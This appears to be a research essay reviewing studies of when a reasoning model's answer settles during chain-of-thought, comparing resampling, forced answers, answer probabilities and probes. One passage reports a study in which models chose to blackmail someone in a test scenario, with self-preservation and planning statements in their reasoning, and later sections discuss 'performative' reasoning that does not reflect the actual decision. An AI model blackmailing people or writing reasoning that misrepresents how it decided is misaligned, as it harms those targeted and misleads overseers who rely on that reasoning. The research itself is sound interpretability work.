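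Editing a model's reasoning has had mixed effects on its answers. In the study by Cox and colleagues, misleading reasoning changed many of the answers. But in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that nine reasoning models usually recovered. They took problems that all the models had solved, interrupted the reasoning at five points and inserted material such as a false mathematical fact, a wrong step or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. In most cases, a majority of eight continuations still reached the right answer. The models recovered less often from early edits than from late ones, and recovering from irrelevant or misleading text could more than triple the length of the reasoning.

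An intention could explain why the models returned to their original answers after an interruption, but they could also have solved the problems again, since the problems had correct answers and the questions were still in the prompt. Similarly, someone who loses her place in a sum and starts over will usually get the same total without having decided on it beforehand.

A choice with no correct answer is a better test. Macar and colleagues gave four reasoning models a scenario in which they could blackmail someone, then inserted sentences into the models' reasoning, such as ones that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other responses made little difference to how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail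 completely.

A model may ignore an inserted objection because it doesn't fit the surrounding text, yet change course when it raises the same consideration in its own words. Ignoring the objection therefore doesn't show that the model is holding to a decision. The researchers also removed sentences and resampled, repeating this whenever similar content reappeared. Statements of self-preservation were easy to remove and had little effect on the outcome. Important planning statements kept coming back, and keeping them out had a large effect. This is closer to the persistence that Bratman describes, but the scenario and the earlier reasoning were still in the text, so the model may have been working out the same plan again each time.

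## When the outcome becomes settled during a response

Resampling from successive points in a response can also show when the outcome settles, meaning that nearly all continuations from then on end the same way. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled 20 solutions to difficult maths problems, written by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They generated 100 continuations from the start of each sentence and treated the answer as settled once more than 98 percent of them gave the same answer.

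The average solution had 144 sentences, so finding when one answer became settled this way takes more than 14,000 continuations. Most researchers use methods that need less computation, which measure different things.

| Method | What researchers do at each point | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Let the model finish its reasoning many times | How the response is likely to end |
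| Forced answer | Cut the reasoning short and make the model answer | What the model would answer now |
| Answer probabilities | Compare the probabilities of specified answers as the next words | Which of those answers the model favours now |
| Probe | Predict the final answer from hidden states | What a classifier can extract about the ending |

Papers use the word "commitment" for results from several of these methods, although the methods can give very different dates for the same response.

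### What a forced answer measures

Bogdan and colleagues used a problem about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's reasoning first headed towards 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the initial zero doesn't count. If we stopped a model just after it multiplied five by four, it would probably answer 20. Another model might also answer 20 at that point, even if it always corrected for the extra zero a few sentences later when allowed to continue. In that case, its final answer of 19 would be settled from the start.

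Let $f_t$ be the probability of an outcome if the model has to answer right after token $t$, and let $p_t$ be its probability if the model continues, as before. At the end of the reasoning the two are equal. Before that,

$$p_t - f_t = \mathbb{E}[f_{\text{end}} - f_t]$$

so the gap between them is the change we should expect in the forced answer over the rest of the reasoning. The expected value of $p_t$ stays constant, but $f_t$ can move in a predictable direction. When a model that counts reliably gets a parity question, $f_t$ for the correct answer starts near 0.5 and climbs towards 1, while $p_t$ is close to 1 throughout.

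Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, derive this relation for correct answers and show how large the gap can be. They took 90 points at which a small reasoning model already gave the correct forced answer to a maths problem. At each point, they inserted a sentence saying that the model had made an error and that the answer was a different number. Forced answers immediately afterwards were correct 32.2 percent of the time and repeated the false number 64.4 percent of the time. But when the model continued reasoning, it reached the correct answer 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 94.4 percent without the insertion. A researcher who looked only at the forced answers would have concluded that the model had changed its mind.

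Without such interference, the model usually keeps a correct forced answer. Zhou and colleagues found 379 points at which the same model first gave a correct forced answer, and sampled four continuations from each. At 348 of these points, all four continuations kept the answer, and on average continuing lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. Incorrect forced answers changed more often. When the researchers followed a 7-billion-parameter model's responses that were still running after 2,048 tokens, the accuracy of the forced answers rose by 20 percentage points over the next 2,048 tokens. A forced answer therefore predicts the final answer better when it is correct. The researcher may know whether it is correct, but a probe's training label doesn't include that information.

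Forced answers and resampling can also give different results about which parts of the reasoning matter. Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences containing calculations had the largest effects when they forced answers, but sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty had the largest effects when they resampled full continuations. Once the model has chosen a method, it may be nearly certain to carry out the calculation, so the plan changes the likely ending even though the forced answer doesn't change until the model does the arithmetic.

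### Which answer the model favours now

Zhang and colleagues date settlement from the model's own probabilities, without sampling answers or training a probe. For a yes/no question, they compute

$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text so far}) - \log P(\text{no} \mid \text{text so far})$$

Here $P(\text{yes})$ is the total probability that the model will next write one of several specified versions of "yes", and $P(\text{no})$ is the same for "no". If $\delta_t$ is 2, "yes" has about 88 percent of the two answers' combined probability. The commitment time is the first token at which the eventual answer is more probable by at least this margin and after which the other answer is never more probable. The lead is the number of tokens from then until a simple program can read the answer in the text.

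In their main task, Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in a five-line template with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". They also reworded the prompt, changed the answer words to "affirmative" and "negative", and tried a task that compares two sums. The last column below is the difference between the two averages.

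| Task | Answer readable at token | Lead in tokens | Preference stable from about token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 43.1 | 17.4 | 26 |
| Parity, reworded prompt | 53.8 | 19.7 | 34 |
| Parity, different answer words | 41.3 | 17.2 | 24 |
| Comparing two sums | 36.6 | 31.1 | 5 |

In the main parity task, the preference became stable about 26 tokens into the response, more than halfway to the verdict. It settled long after the prompt ended, but before the answer appeared in the required form.

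The lead also overstates how early the answer was available. The program registers an answer only at the verdict, although the line above it already shows whether the total is even or odd. The median lead in the main task was only 10 tokens, roughly the length of the last two lines, so in a typical response the preference probably became stable around when the model finished writing the total. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with stricter templates, the average lead for parity fell to 3.5 tokens, which may be little more than the gap between "even" and "yes".

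The measure is much like a forced answer, because it compares two verdicts as the next thing the model might write, even when the model is in the middle of the first sum and about to write something else. The responses came from greedy decoding, so the prompt had already fixed each outcome. Yet $\delta_t$ changed sign an average of 4.3 times per response in the main task.

The commitment time can also only be identified in hindsight, because we need the rest of the response to tell that the preference won't change again. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule without hindsight, which predicts the favoured answer as soon as the margin reaches 2 and the last three available readings agree. In the main parity task, this rule made its predictions almost as soon as the response began, and only 52 percent of them were right. So the model could strongly favour one verdict at the start even when that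 preference was almost no help in predicting its eventual answer.

The same rule was right 95 percent of the time for comparing sums, perhaps because one sum is often obviously larger. More careful rules also worked for parity. In the stricter version, a rule that waited until the response was about two-thirds complete predicted all 29 test answers correctly.

The wording of the answers also matters. In the stricter version, Zhang and colleagues compared scores for the bare answer words with scores for the complete final line. The same answer scored highest with both wordings at 89 to 100 percent of positions, depending on the task. They therefore describe $\delta_t$ as a preference among specified continuations and don't claim that it measures what the model believes.

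### Easy questions and hard ones

A model made to answer before it reasons often gives the same answer as it does after reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of several models before the first sentence and after every sentence, closed the thinking section and made the model answer each time. They report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed during the reasoning for only 32 percent of queries. When it did change, the model wrote an average of 760 more reasoning tokens after the last change.

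Those averages cover four very different tasks. The next table gives the share of responses in which the forced answer never changed, before any smoothing.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Maths with numeric answers | 19.4% | 9.9% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 87.3% |

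On maths problems, the answer nearly always changed at least once. Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed about seven times per response, though many of these changes lasted only a sentence or two. Datta and colleagues smooth the data by ignoring an answer until it has persisted for several sentences. Smoothing makes the sequence of answers easier to follow but also raises the share of responses whose answer counts as never changing.

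The tool result is weaker evidence for an early decision than it looks, because the task required the model to choose exactly one tool from a list. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied whether a model would use a tool at all, but here it couldn't decline. If someone asks for the weather and only one tool reports it, the prompt nearly determines which tool the model will choose, much as the rules determine a chess player's move when only one is legal.

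Like the answers Cox and colleagues obtained without reasoning, a stable forced answer doesn't show when the model found it, because a model will answer an easy question the same way each time. Answers with and without reasoning agree less often in forecasting, where the right answer is uncertain. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a forecasting model's answer without reasoning matched its most common answer with reasoning on 67 percent of test questions, and on only 56 percent of questions about early 2026.

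In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easy and hard questions. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B questions from MMLU, many of which need only recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At successive points in the reasoning, they tried to identify the model's final answer in three ways: by forcing an answer, with a probe, and by having another language model read the text so far. Linear probes on a single token's hidden state performed near chance, so the researchers used a probe that combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far and learns which to weight most heavily.

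On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the model reading the text needed much more of the reasoning to identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the model reading the text improved during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, their slopes differed by an average of 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between the benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, with average differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

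They call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. In one example, the question was what people had meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90 percent directly after the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times without any change in the probe's prediction.

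This is good evidence that the written deliberation made little difference in that response. It is weaker evidence of an earlier decision, because the probe may have detected information in the model about which option was correct, as Kirin's seems to have done. The text reader was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers let it reply "N/A" when the reasoning hadn't yet indicated an answer, to make it less likely to solve the question itself. If it had tried to solve the easy questions, it might have predicted many of the final answers from the prompt alone.

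In another of their examples, the probe's prediction changed during the response to a question about what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first predicted option B, which would have been right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model accounted for the difference between the versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed too. If the researchers had dated the decision to when the probe first reached 90 percent, they would have got both the time and the answer wrong.

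In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU questions, the probe gave the same answer at least 90 percent probability throughout. Signs of reconsideration, such as backtracking or a sudden realization, appeared less than half as often per step in these responses as in the others. So these signs often accompany real uncertainty. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the signs tend to come before or after changes in the probe's prediction.

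The timing depends on the model as well as the question. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes could decode the answers to MMLU questions earliest in the largest model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, their accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Scalena and colleagues also found that model families differed in which sentence produced the largest jump in the model's confidence in its forced answer. On average, this sentence came after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning in Gemma 4, depending on the task, and after 43 to 68 percent in GPT-OSS-20B.

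These dates apply only to responses in which reasoning helped. Scalena and colleagues left out problems that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and responses in which reasoning raised the model's confidence by less than 0.5. This selection makes sense for studying how answers form, but it means we can't use the dates to work out how often an answer was available at the end of the prompt.

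They argue that text after the jump has little influence on the answer. In competition problems that GPT-OSS-20B had solved, they changed a fifth of the numbers in the text and then forced the model to answer again. When they kept only the text up to the jump and altered numbers in it, 61 percent of the answers stayed the same. When they kept the full text and altered only numbers after the jump, 95 percent did, but the model could still read the unaltered solution from before the jump. The later text did have some influence, since 28 percent of the answers changed when they altered half of its numbers.

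### When refusals settle

Ri and colleagues make a stronger claim about refusals: that reasoning mostly completes a course the model has already set. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on harmful requests, many of them disguised, and on harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. They counted a final response as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers labelled it as one.

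At the first reasoning token, their probe had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.95 and a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant responses) of 76 to 88 percent. When the researchers pooled harmful and harmless requests, the AUROCs were 0.90 to 0.97, so the lower figures evidently come from scoring the two groups separately. A probe that detected only whether a request was harmful would have an AUROC near 0.5 within each group, so this probe must have detected something more specific.

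Something in the prompt could still explain the result. The text-based control used only the first token the model generated, so it doesn't measure how well a classifier could have done by reading the request, which might have been unusually blatant or well disguised.

Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 positions from the start of the request to the end of the prompt. Prediction was weak for most of the request and improved sharply near the end, where they suggest the refusal outcome consolidates. Some improvement is inevitable, because a hidden state halfway through a request can't contain anything about the second half. The sharp rise is still informative, but it could reflect the model finishing its interpretation of the request as much as choosing a response.

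Once the reasoning began, the hidden states of eventual refusals and eventual compliant responses became harder to separate, and then easier again towards the end. This resembles the dip in the tool-call probes. To find out whether the outcome itself had become less certain, Ri and colleagues sampled eight reasoning traces for each prompt. They cut each one after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its length, and sampled eight final responses from each cut. If a fraction $q$ of the responses from one cut are refusals, its continuation variance is

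$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they are evenly split. (With only eight samples, a true coin flip would give 0.875 on average.) Averaged over traces and prompts, it was below 0.2 in all four models after 20 percent of the reasoning, and it fell further at later cuts. The outcome became more certain over a stretch in which the hidden states became less informative about it, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to when the outcome becomes settled.

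An average of 0.2 could mean that about 5 percent of the responses from every cut differ from the rest, or that responses split evenly at one cut in five and all agree at the others. In both cases, most cuts led to consistent responses.

"Continuation" is a slightly misleading name for these responses. Ri and colleagues sampled final responses from the truncated reasoning, and in another experiment with truncated traces, they state that they forced the model to give its final answer at the cut. The eight samples therefore appear to be forced responses too, which show what the model would do if it stopped there, without the remaining 80 percent of the reasoning.

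The forced response can change from one cut to the next even if the variance is low at every cut. Suppose a model refuses in 2 percent of forced responses after a fifth of the reasoning and in 98 percent after four-fifths. The continuation variance is about 0.08 at both points, although the outcome has reversed. Responses did shift somewhat in the experiments, where most models tended to become more compliant when given more of their reasoning. To show that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20 percent of the reasoning, we would need to compare $q$ at that point with the full response to the same trace, or resample the remaining reasoning.

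The comparison with no reasoning at all has a similar limitation. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 32 responses with reasoning and 32 without. The majority outcome was the same in both sets for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the type of request. But if reasoning raises a prompt's refusal rate from 55 to 95 percent, the majority stays the same even though the outcome has gone from nearly even to nearly settled.

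### Deliberation after the outcome has settled

Ri and colleagues also examined passages in which the reasoning seems to change sides, for example by raising a safety concern after planning to help. Three language models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Only 15 to 34 percent of traces contained a change of side. For each change, the researchers sampled 100 final responses from just before it and 100 from just after it.

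In this analysis, an outcome counts as locked if at least 95 percent of the earlier responses agree. About 74 percent of the changes overall (range 73 to 77 percent) occurred when the outcome was already locked. Between 71 and 92 percent had no statistically significant effect on the final response. When a change did have an effect, it was nearly always in the direction the text suggested.

This is some of the best evidence that apparent deliberation can be inconsequential. However, the 74 percent covers only changes of side, and many of these may have had little room to affect the outcome. If 98 percent of forced responses are already refusals, a passage that turns towards refusal can raise the rate by only two percentage points. Such a passage may simply reflect an outcome that earlier reasoning produced. A passage that turns away from a settled outcome and has no effect on it is stronger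 evidence that the deliberation is inconsequential.

The cuts here also come partway through the reasoning, often after many sentences, so an outcome can be settled by then even if it wasn't at the end of the prompt.

### How an open prompt can lead to settled responses

For a borderline request, half of a model's reasoning traces might begin by noting a danger and half by noting a legitimate use. If the first kind always ends in refusal and the second always ends in help, the two outcomes are equally likely before the model writes its first few sentences. After those sentences, all responses from the same trace agree, so the continuation variance is zero.

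| Prompt | Refusal rate after the opening of each trace | Continuation variance | Refusal rate from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 100% in every trace | 0 | 100% |
| Open, with an early fork | 100% in half the traces, 0% in the other half | 0 | 50% |
| Open throughout | 50% in every trace | 1 | 50% |

The first two prompts have the same continuation variance, because the measure averages over traces after looking inside each one. To tell them apart, we have to add the variation between traces. If $\bar q$ is the average of $q$ over traces from one prompt, then

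$$4\bar q(1-\bar q) = \mathbb{E}[4q(1-q)] + 4\operatorname{Var}(q)$$

The left side measures how open the outcome is for the prompt as a whole, and the first term on the right is the continuation variance. For the early fork, the left side is 1 and the continuation variance is 0, so all the uncertainty comes from the second term, which measures how much the outcome depends on which trace the model starts. Ri and colleagues collected eight traces per prompt, enough to estimate this second term, but their measure of continuation variance leaves it out.

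Such forks may not be rare. Kortukov and colleagues resampled complete responses and found that, for every model and behaviour they tested, at least 23 percent of prompts produced both outcomes. One of those models was GPT-OSS-20B, which Ri and colleagues also used, though with different prompts.

The first-token probe doesn't rule out early forks either. If 30 percent of prompts forked evenly after the state the probe reads and the other 70 percent were already settled, a perfect probe would still be right 85 percent of the time, which is within the range Ri and colleagues found. Every response could then lock early, with a continuation variance of zero, even though 30 percent of the prompts had no settled outcome when generation began.
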